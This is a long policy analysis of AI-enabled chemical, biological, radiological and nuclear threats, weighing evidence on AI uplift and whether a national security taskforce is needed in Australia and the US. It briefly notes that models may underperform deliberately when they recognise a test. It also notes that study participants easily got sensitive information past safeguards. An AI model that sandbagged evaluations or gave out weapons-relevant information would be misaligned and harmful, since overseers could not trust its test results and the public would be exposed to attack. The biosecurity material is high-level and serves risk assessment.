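In its *AI Legislation Stress Test* of August 2025, Good Ancestors tried to measure how well Australia was prepared for five threats from general-purpose AI. Using a method adapted from Britain's national risk assessment, 64 experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how bad that harm might be. Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic costs. The results below come from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to Home Affairs on cyber security. "High impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs.

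| Threat | Experts who called current measures inadequate | Experts who gave at least a 55% chance of moderate harm | Experts who expected high impact if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI agents | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| AI agents exceeding their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control over an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

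"Access to dangerous capabilities" is the closest of the five to AI-enabled weapons threats, and the experts made it their top priority. According to The Strategist, they put the chance of at least moderate harm at 40 to 50 percent. If it happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage a year. Only a third chose a probability of 55 percent or more, so the 40 to 50 percent range is probably the middle answer on a fixed scale. The threat seems to have ranked first because of its severity, as 42 percent of the experts expected more than 1,000 deaths or over A$20 billion in damage.

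These numbers are weak evidence about CBRN weapons, because the category also includes cyberattacks. One serious ransomware attack on an Australian company could cost more than A$20 million. An expert who thought such an attack fairly likely and an AI-assisted biological attack almost impossible could still have answered 40 to 50 percent, so it is a misreading to quote that figure as the probability of a CBRN attack.

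It is also unclear how well the 64 experts represent informed opinion. The press release says they come from universities, law firms and AI labs, and the submission lists expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. Neither explains how Good Ancestors recruited them or how many people declined. The press release quotes three contributors besides the report's own authors: the head of AI safety at a nonprofit, a philosopher and an AI governance researcher. Some of the others may know about weapons, but the published descriptions do not mention chemistry, biology or CBRN defence.

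Good Ancestors was already campaigning for reforms. It helps organise Australians for AI Safety, whose 2025 election scorecard rated political parties on their support for an AI safety institute and an AI Act, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The charity's submission cited the survey to support the same two policies. Sadler also led a workshop for people who wanted to write to a national security consultation, which included a review of Good Ancestors' draft, according to *Help shape Australia's national security future*. An advocacy group can run a fair survey, but similar submissions can't be assumed to be independent opinions.

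Another expert study gives the ranking some support. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists dangerous capabilities, competition between developers and weaponization as the most severe risks up to 2030. It sets a much higher bar for catastrophe, at more than a million deaths or US$100 billion in damage. The underlying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), states that the core team had no competing interests and collected the experts' answers anonymously. However, Saeri also contributed to the Good Ancestors survey, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

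The survey's most useful finding is that 84 percent of the experts thought Australia's measures against dangerous capabilities were inadequate. They answered before the government had an AI Safety Institute or a National AI Plan, so some might answer differently now. The finding is also not evidence for a taskforce over other reforms, because someone who wanted more customs inspectors or a law on gene synthesis could have given the same answer.

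### Private companies and fast releases

CBRN agencies built their expertise around materials, equipment and the people who handle them, and governments developed much of the relevant technology. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers contrast AI with nuclear technology, which came out of government laboratories such as Los Alamos. Private companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States, and a few firms hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. The companies lack national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country.

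A government therefore has to learn about new models largely from the companies that sell them. In its rapid review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet acknowledges that developers have the best view of their models' abilities and emerging risks, but that even they do not know the full extent of the risks. Developers may also be slow to share what they know. OpenAI did not disclose its June 2026 breach of an Australian government web portal until September.

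In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. If the government agrees, someone will have to decide which agency examines which model, and for what. A taskforce could do this, although Home Affairs could too.

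The speed of AI development makes the problem harder. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the release of a new model is now a national security event. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and rejects what he calls "safetyism", so the concern extends beyond people who favour strict regulation. He estimates that open-weight models catch up with frontier models in about three months on average. If testers found a dangerous ability in a new commercial model, people might be able to download a model with a similar ability about three months later.

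Departments tend to plan over much longer periods. Australia's cyber security strategy runs from 2023 to 2030, and Good Ancestors complained that the discussion paper for its next phase, to 2028, barely mentioned AI. In 2022 the government began a ten-year, A$10 billion expansion of the Australian Signals Directorate. Shoebridge (2026), in *Australia’s AI complacency*, likens continuing with that plan to breeding faster horses in the age of aircraft.

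Shoebridge's argument only partly supports a taskforce. He thinks agencies' existing approaches are unfit for the latest models, but he is writing about cyberattacks and is scornful of the new coordination office in the prime minister's department. He would rather security agencies adopt frontier AI quickly, in partnership with the companies that make it.

A taskforce could speed up decisions, but it could not train microbiologists or equip laboratories any faster. It could also become slow. In late 2025 Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals about the planned AI Safety Institute, and some warned that red tape could deter the best candidates, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). Recruitment might be even harder for a unit that required high-level security clearances.

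### What the taskforce would do

The proposed taskforce would have five main functions. The first is to keep a single threat assessment that combines intelligence about who wants CBRN weapons with technical evidence about what AI models can do. At present, an intelligence analyst may know that a group is interested in a toxic chemical without knowing that a new model is good at chemistry, and the model's testers may not know about the group. The taskforce would revise the assessment after important model releases instead of waiting for an annual review.

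The taskforce would also commission classified tests of models. The AI institutes know how to question a model and weapons scientists know whether the answers would work, so the taskforce would not need its own laboratory. It would choose the most urgent questions and make sure the testers had the secret information they needed. A test designed around what a particular hostile group lacks is more informative than a general chemistry test.

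Assigning tasks is the function most likely to cause friction. The taskforce would use the assessment to set tasks with deadlines, such as asking the health department to check medicine stocks or the export office to review a list of equipment. Each department would keep its legal powers and carry out the work itself. Because the taskforce could not order a minister to act, the arrangement would work only if departments believed that the head of government would back its requests.

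Exercises would show whether these arrangements worked. Conventional exercises often start with casualties, but the taskforce's would start earlier, perhaps with an ambiguous test result and a company that wants to release its model within days. Participants would have to decide who calls the company, who tells the police and who can see the evidence.

Finally, the taskforce would report gaps, including missing powers, unfunded jobs and duties that each of two agencies thought belonged to the other. Suppose testers found that an upcoming open-weight model could help with a step that had defeated earlier terrorist groups. The developer could not recall the model after release, so the taskforce might ask regulators to tighten checks on suppliers of the equipment needed for that step. If no regulator had that power, the taskforce would tell the national security adviser, who could ask ministers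 to change the law.

### Who should it report to?

A taskforce could report to a minister, an intelligence chief, the national security adviser or the head of government. The choice affects what information it sees and whose cooperation it can expect.

A minister could give the taskforce money and legal backing. The United States tried a version of this in 2024, when the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, set up a group to test AI models for national security risks. Its members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. This arrangement suits technical cooperation, but a commerce secretary cannot overrule a defence secretary, and a department that promotes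 the AI industry may be reluctant to delay a product.

An intelligence chief would have the best access to secret intelligence on hostile states and groups. The Strategist's *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community’s radar* urged a 2024 review of Australia's ten intelligence agencies to give special attention to catastrophic risks. President Trump has chosen an intelligence chief, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force. But intelligence agencies assess threats and do not stock hospitals or inspect laboratories. Companies and universities may also hesitate to share information about their users with a body run by an intelligence chief.

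Reporting directly to the head of government would give the taskforce the most authority, but few leaders have time to supervise a technical unit, so in practice an aide would do it. ChannelNews' *Albanese Unveils ‘World-First’ AI Office With New Rules For Data Centres* lists national security among the areas Australia's Office of AI will coordinate, alongside investment, education and jobs, although Albanese left the main responsibility for security with other ministers. A weapons taskforce in such an office would have to compete with economic priorities for attention.

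Putting the taskforce under the national security adviser is a compromise between these options, since the adviser has access to both intelligence and the leader. Suppose testers discover a dangerous ability in a model that hospitals already use. The intelligence agencies want to keep the finding secret, the health department wants to warn hospitals, and the industry minister wants to protect an investment deal. None of them can overrule the others, but the adviser can take the dispute to the prime minister that day.

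Under Australia's critical infrastructure law, the Australian Signals Directorate already needs the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister to step in during a serious cyber incident, as Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) explains. If Australia recreated the post of national security adviser, an adviser with a taskforce could prepare such decisions in advance.

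### The proposals behind the design

None of the main Australian submissions or American reports sets out this whole design. Good Ancestors, whose survey is the best-known evidence of a risk that no institution is responsible for, asked for a safety institute, an AI Act and a crisis plan. Its *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) backed giving a minister more power to direct critical infrastructure companies, which would strengthen an existing institution.

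The nearest match is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which Janet Egan and two colleagues published in November 2025 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Egan had earlier served on a critical technologies taskforce while working in the Australian prime minister's department. The Trump administration had released an AI Action Plan that July. Egan and her colleagues thought it was a good blueprint but lacked some of the authority and money needed to carry it out. They argued that the federal government needed three capacities.

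They call the first situational awareness, meaning the ability to detect new AI capabilities and understand their implications for security. They would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, the lead agency for AI risks and fund it adequately. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The government would prepare a plan to require companies to share information and test for dangerous capabilities if voluntary cooperation failed.

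The second capacity is policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly when the evidence changes. Egan and her co-authors propose a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Officials would prepare policies for different scenarios, and the group would report regularly to Congress. The third capacity is incident response. They want joint rehearsals by companies, charities and agencies, and a process for learning from each incident.

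The three capacities should reinforce each other. A test result can prompt a new rule, and testers can learn what they missed from a badly handled incident. Egan and colleagues also argue that preparation protects innovation, because a disaster could turn the public against AI much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. This argument may appeal to an administration that dislikes regulation, but it does not show that their working group would prevent a disaster.

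Unlike the taskforce, the CNAS design covers cyberattacks and malfunctioning AI as well as weapons, and it gives the technical lead to an existing body outside the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also concentrates on technical assessment and adds emergency coordination. Other American groups want a fusion centre for information about AI risks, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The table shows where each part of the taskforce design comes from.

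| Part of the design | Closest proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single threat assessment | Global Shield Australia | Assesses national cyber risk, including catastrophic scenarios |
| Model testing | Egan and colleagues; Mahmood | CAISI or other existing agencies lead |
| Coordination of departments | Egan and colleagues | A working group, with no stated power to assign tasks |
| Exercises | Open Forum; Egan and colleagues | Cover AI incidents of all kinds |
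| Reports on gaps | Global Shield Australia; Egan and colleagues | A review of crisis powers in Australia; reports to Congress in the United States |
| Link to the national security adviser | Egan and colleagues | National Security Council shares the lead |
| Focus on CBRN weapons | The Strategist | Wants rules for developers, incident reporting and diplomacy |

The people who made these proposals have therefore not endorsed the taskforce. Many share its supporters' worries, but most would give the work to a testing institute, a regulator or an existing department. The Australian government is also planning an AI safety regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). A regulator might be able to make companies report dangerous capabilities, but it would not normally tell intelligence agencies or hospitals how to respond.

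### Money, attention and secrecy

A taskforce under the adviser would probably have no budget beyond its own salaries. If it asked the health department to buy more medicine, the department could agree and then do nothing because it had no spare money. Supporters can answer that departments already have budgets and that a small unit is cheap. That argument works for phone calls and exercises, but less well for laboratories and stockpiles. A better answer would be to let the taskforce comment on departments' spending plans before ministers approve them. The CNAS proposal avoids part of the problem by putting model testing in a body that Congress can fund directly.

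The taskforce would also depend on the attention of the president or prime minister. Departments would cooperate while they thought the leader cared, but might stop after an election or a new crisis. A law could make the taskforce harder to abolish, and regular reports to the legislature would make neglect easier to see. But Tulsi Gabbard cut back the American national counterproliferation centre even though the law required the country to have one. The record of earlier coordinating offices is the best evidence on how often such offices are neglected or cut back.

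Secrecy is harder to deal with because the people who need the taskforce's conclusions include hospital managers, DNA suppliers and state police, most of whom have no high-level clearance. Some test results would be dangerous to publish, and intelligence agencies would share little with a unit that could not protect their sources. Global Shield Australia recommends unclassified summaries of risk assessments, because emergency plans rely partly on people who had no role in the classified work. A hospital could learn from a summary which symptoms to look for without learning how testers questioned the model.

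Secrecy could also make mistakes harder to correct. Arnold and Mauroni worry about officials who plan around untested scenarios, and outsiders would find such a scenario harder to challenge in a classified assessment. In the United States, the adviser does not need Senate confirmation, so legislators have less control over the post than over a cabinet department. A permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI, which the Australian committee proposed, could provide some oversight if its members could see the evidence. The taskforce could also invite cleared specialists from outside government to question its assumptions, including some who doubt that AI has changed the threat much.

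## How much AI changes the weapons threat

AI could worsen the CBRN threat by increasing the number of people who can carry out an attack, or by helping someone create a weapon that existing controls miss. If it does little of either, existing agencies can probably cope by expanding their current work. Most of the evidence concerns biology, and much of it comes from studies in which volunteers answered questions or wrote plans, because testing whether AI helps people carry out real attacks would be unethical.

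### What limited past attackers

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more resources than almost any other non-state group that has tried to build chemical or biological weapons, including plenty of money, members with scientific training and its own chemical plant. In March 1995, its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The death toll would probably have been much higher if the cult had made a purer agent and released it less crudely. Its repeated attempts at biological attacks, using a toxin and a bacterium, caused no confirmed casualties, and scientists later found that the bacterium was a harmless vaccine strain.

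A capable AI model might have solved some of these problems. It could have explained why the biological attacks were failing, for example, although the cult would still have needed to find a dangerous strain. It might also have replaced some of the specialists. A smaller group is harder for police to infiltrate, so this could matter even if the weapon were no better.

In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a chatbot would have added little, because the attacker already had the expertise, the material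 and a laboratory. Very few people have all three, and hardly any of them want to kill anyone.

Less skilled attackers usually fail. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, mainly because the people involved made poor-quality material. In November 2025, police in Gujarat, India, broke up an alleged ricin plot by a doctor and two accomplices. The doctor had used search engines and at least one AI chatbot to research materials and suppliers, but had not managed to produce the poison.

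AI is most likely to help with the part of these failures that came from a lack of knowledge. It does less for someone who can't get the materials, has never used the equipment or has a suspicious neighbour. Researchers have mostly tried to measure how much AI helps with missing knowledge, starting with the information the models contain.

### Answers to virology questions

SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, led development of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Newer models score higher. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists scores of about 30 percent for a 2024 model, 52 percent for a 2026 model and 22 percent for experts.

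AI companies used to cite low scores on such tests as evidence that their models were safe. METR points out that they can no longer do so, because models now beat experts on most of the tests. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner might not know what to ask, and answering them requires no practical skill. The scores could also understate a model's abilities, because a model that recognises a test may underperform on it.

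In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary people could use this knowledge. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading models from the first half of 2025.

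Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

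This is strong evidence of uplift in knowledge. It would translate into more attacks only if knowledge were what most would-be attackers lacked.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less uplift. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a virus that does not cause disease. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Participants received no instruction beyond safety training and a short introduction to AI.

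Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the difference means little. But 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

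The result surprised many specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of a 12 percent success rate without AI and 27 percent with it. According to METR, several people then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

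They may have been too quick to do so. So few participants finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but a determined attacker might keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

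Bad advice from the models also explains more of the failures than it first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right components on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original figures suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 had succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right components and method, which raises the success rate among those who could have succeeded from 21 to 41 percent.

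Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift. This weakens the argument that tacit knowledge, know-how gained only through practice, will keep the public safe. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They have decades of laboratory experience between them, but their essay argues this point without measuring it. SecureBio staff also worked on the virology test, the computer study and the reanalysis, so these are not independent sources of concern.

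A new trial would take time. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR would like a trial every six months. Even at that pace, newer models would usually have overtaken the ones tested by the time the results came out.

### Weapons other than pandemic viruses

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container to a briefing at the White House complex. It held test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had supplied the instructions. Hersman and Nelson tell this story to explain why officials take AI-enabled pandemics seriously. They think other weapons have received less attention as a result.

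Hersman and Nelson want separate tests of whether AI models could help with attacks using chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Such attacks would kill fewer people than a pandemic but are more probable. Some companies publish the results of their pandemic tests but not whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. A company that looks only for pandemic plots could miss this early sign.

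*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), published five months later, supports their case for separate tests. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans for imaginary scenarios, with or without an unreleased AI model. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if AI produced a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one rating. The improvement had to appear both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for those who revised an existing one.

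The last column below gives the specialists' lowest average estimate of the chance that an AI-assisted plan would deliver the weapon. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material, not building a bomb.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift? | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instructions | Estimated chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
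| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The model gave material help only with radiological weapons and helped least with biological ones, so a developer that tested only for pandemic risks would have missed the problem. Chemical plans scored highly for expert-level instructions but were not materially better than plans written with a search engine, so such instructions were a poor measure of how much the model helped. After the researchers changed the model's training and content filters, it passed a second round of tests.

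Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimated chances of delivery are informed guesses. The trial also included only people with little training. Still, it suggests that a regulator of radioactive sources may have as much reason to follow developments in AI as a health department does.

### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold but not the second, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if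 it had no safeguards. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic asked teams of experts to use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on research problems. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, a less capable Anthropic model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, agrees that the model did not reach the second threshold. He complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind.

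OpenAI has treated its leading models as "high" in biology since July 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists a 2026 model that kept this rating, though its developer called the biological uplift "modest". Two leading companies therefore already act as if their best models could help amateurs with known weapons. The laboratory trial alone would not justify this much caution, but a company can apply safeguards simply because it cannot rule out a danger.

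Company tests vary in quality. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historic pandemic virus, using only the AI model they were given. The report concludes that neither of the two models tested offered material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small, one result was a significant outlier and there was no laboratory work. A test this small could not have ruled out a dangerous effect.

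Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so the company's judgements in June and September may not be exactly comparable. To know whether the threat is growing, officials need a measure that stays the same from one model to the next.

The thresholds describe what a model can do without safeguards, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets Fable, the safeguarded version, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Safeguards can also block legitimate science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology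 and toxicology. If Mahmood is right about how fast open-weight models catch up, safeguards like these delay public access to dangerous capabilities by only about three months.

### Designs that existing controls might miss

Chatbots mostly help people with weapons that already exist. Specialised AI design tools could allow someone to create a new weapon that is not covered by lists of controlled substances and organisms.

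In an early example from chemistry, researchers reversed the goal of an AI system for finding new drugs, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* revisited the case in September 2026. The molecules were only computer predictions, however, and Kaszeta argued that most new compounds would make poor weapons.

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators published a more direct test of existing controls in *Science*. They used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, including toxins, and produced more than 70,000 variants on a computer. Four programs that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of these variants. After most of the software makers updated their products, the programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

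The team did not make any of the toxins, so the study tested the screening software but not whether the designs were dangerous. An AI-designed protein may look functional in a computer model but not work in the lab. Better software helps only if suppliers use it, and the U.S. screening policy is still overdue.

Both sides can cite this episode. Existing companies and experts found the weakness and largely repaired it within months, without a new government body. But the discovery depended on a private company's researchers choosing to look for it, and no public agency had a duty to do so.

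Designing a whole virus is harder than designing one protein. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in Science in 2026 that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some differed markedly from any known natural virus.

This shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it could design one that infects people. The researchers deliberately left such viruses out of the training data. They also started from a small, well-studied virus and had the skills to build and test hundreds of candidates. A novice with the same software would face most of the difficulties that stopped participants in the laboratory trial.

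Design tools are therefore a greater concern when trained scientists use them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so these cases were not necessarily weapons plots.

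Evidence about governments is even weaker. A state programme could combine AI with skilled staff, secret data and years of work, and no public trial comes close to reproducing those conditions. Hersman and colleagues drew up a list of research priorities from five workshops with specialists in AI safety and CBRN deterrence. The list includes how AI might affect arms races and crises between the United States and China.

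### How small changes could add up

An increase in attackers' chance of success can look small and still matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people each attempt an attack with a 0.1 percent chance of success. On average, one will succeed. If AI raises the chance to 1 percent, ten will. A new control that stops half of those ten would still leave five times as many successful attacks as before. To get back to one, it would have to stop 90 percent.

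The original 0.1 percent could come from three separate obstacles: learning what to do, getting the materials, and making and using the weapon. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of overcoming each one, the chance of overcoming all three is 0.1 percent. If AI made the first step certain and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 1 percent. Better advice could not raise it further, because the other two obstacles would still stop 99 attackers in 100. Halving the chance of getting materials would halve the number of successes, whether or not the attackers used AI.

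This is a good argument for spending on controls over materials. But it assumes the obstacles are independent, and they may not be. A model that helps someone find a careless supplier or correct a laboratory mistake would weaken more than one of them. AI could also lead more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled as well, the expected number of successes would rise from 10 to 20.

Trial results are hard to use in this calculation. If the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory trial applied to a whole attack, one expected success would become 1.4, or about 2.6 at the top of the plausible range. The 4.16-fold result from the computer study does not belong in the calculation because it measures correct answers. Gupta and colleagues counted only estimated improvements of at least ten percentage points, so their rule would have excluded a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, even though that would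 mean ten times as many successful attacks.

An average also does not reflect how severe each attack is. The anthrax letters killed five people, while a pandemic could kill millions. The Good Ancestors estimates do not provide the missing numbers because they also cover cyberattacks.

### Which findings favour which view

The evidence on unskilled attackers mostly supports relying on existing institutions. AI gave them at most modest help in the laboratory, and past weapons plots that failed did so at stages where suppliers, inspectors and the police can already act. But the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect newer ones to do better, so agencies would be taking a risk if they relied on the original result.

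The findings about experts better support the case for a dedicated mission. The developer of one of the most capable models thinks the model could already help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, and the bacteriophage study shows what a skilled team can do with design tools. METR says that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run than trials with novices, and wants researchers to start developing them now. Companies cannot run the most realistic versions alone, because these would use secret information about weapons programmes. A taskforce could commission them, but so could a testing institute with good access to intelligence.

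The results for different weapons also support arguments both for a dedicated mission and for relying on existing institutions. They support Hersman and Nelson's call for broader testing, and someone has to ensure that each kind of weapon is tested separately. But the agencies that would use the results are already specialised. A finding about radiological weapons should go to the regulator that licenses radioactive sources, and a gap in DNA screening to the officials who write the screening rules.

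This evidence doesn't show that a government needs a new body. Even if successful attacks increased tenfold, a government might need more inspectors and laboratory staff before it needed a taskforce. But assessments of AI can go out of date within months, so whichever institution does them will need enough technical staff to keep repeating them.

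## Whether existing agencies have the people and authority

To deal with an AI-enabled weapons threat, an agency needs money, the legal power to act on a model or a company, and specialists who understand both weapons and AI. It can easily have one of these without the others. A health department with a large budget may have no right to inspect an AI model, and a testing centre with excellent scientists may get access to a model only if the developer agrees. A government can address a shortage of specialists by hiring people or moving them between offices, but it usually needs the legislature to approve more money or new powers over private companies.

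The United States is the best-documented case. It has many of the world's experts on CBRN weapons and most of the leading AI companies, but since 2025 it has cut back several of the offices that connected the two fields.

### The White House biosecurity team

By the end of Joe Biden's presidency in January 2025, the White House had a team of up to 30 people working on biological security. They coordinated the many agencies that deal with dangerous organisms and gave scientific advice to senior officials. In an August 2026 article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Washington Post reported that the team shrank rapidly after Donald Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

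The White House also removed all the staff from the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in 2022 to lead the response to major outbreaks. The National Security Council lost its health security unit. Wider reorganisations broke up the parts of ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security that handled biological threats.

The White House then relied on a few people who came and went. According to three former officials, they included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. Someone without a clearance cannot read secret intelligence about who is seeking a weapon.

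A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official said the White House had been developing policy for more than a year and that the Biden-era rules on DNA screening were inadequate despite the number of staff who had worked on them. The official did not address questions about the staffing changes.

The Post's account of the cuts comes from four anonymous former officials, so the figure of 30 is not an official count. But three of the four had worked for both Trump and Biden, which makes party loyalty a less likely explanation for their criticism.

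The government has restored some of the lost capacity. The pandemic office reopened in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. By August, OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and the White House was reportedly starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, still thought the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. A government can evidently reopen an office in response to an outbreak, but it needs experts already in place to prevent an attack.

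### Losses that began earlier

The decline in expertise started well before Trump's second term. Arnold and Mauroni list several channels that once brought technical knowledge into policy discussions. Congress ended one of them, an annual report on programmes to counter weapons proliferation, in 2013. The Pentagon closed another, a committee of outside advisers to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, in 2019.

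The third channel was a yearly symposium on countering weapons of mass destruction, which US Strategic Command hosted between 2008 and 2017. Working-level officials and technical specialists met there to agree on recommendations for the Pentagon body that sets military priorities. Special Operations Command took over coordinating this work in 2018. The symposia then declined, and the organisers cancelled them after 2023.

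These channels closed under three presidents, so another change of administration would not necessarily restore them. Arnold and Mauroni do not measure whether the closures made decisions worse. Still, a yearly meeting is inexpensive, and the Pentagon could probably revive it without a new law or institution.

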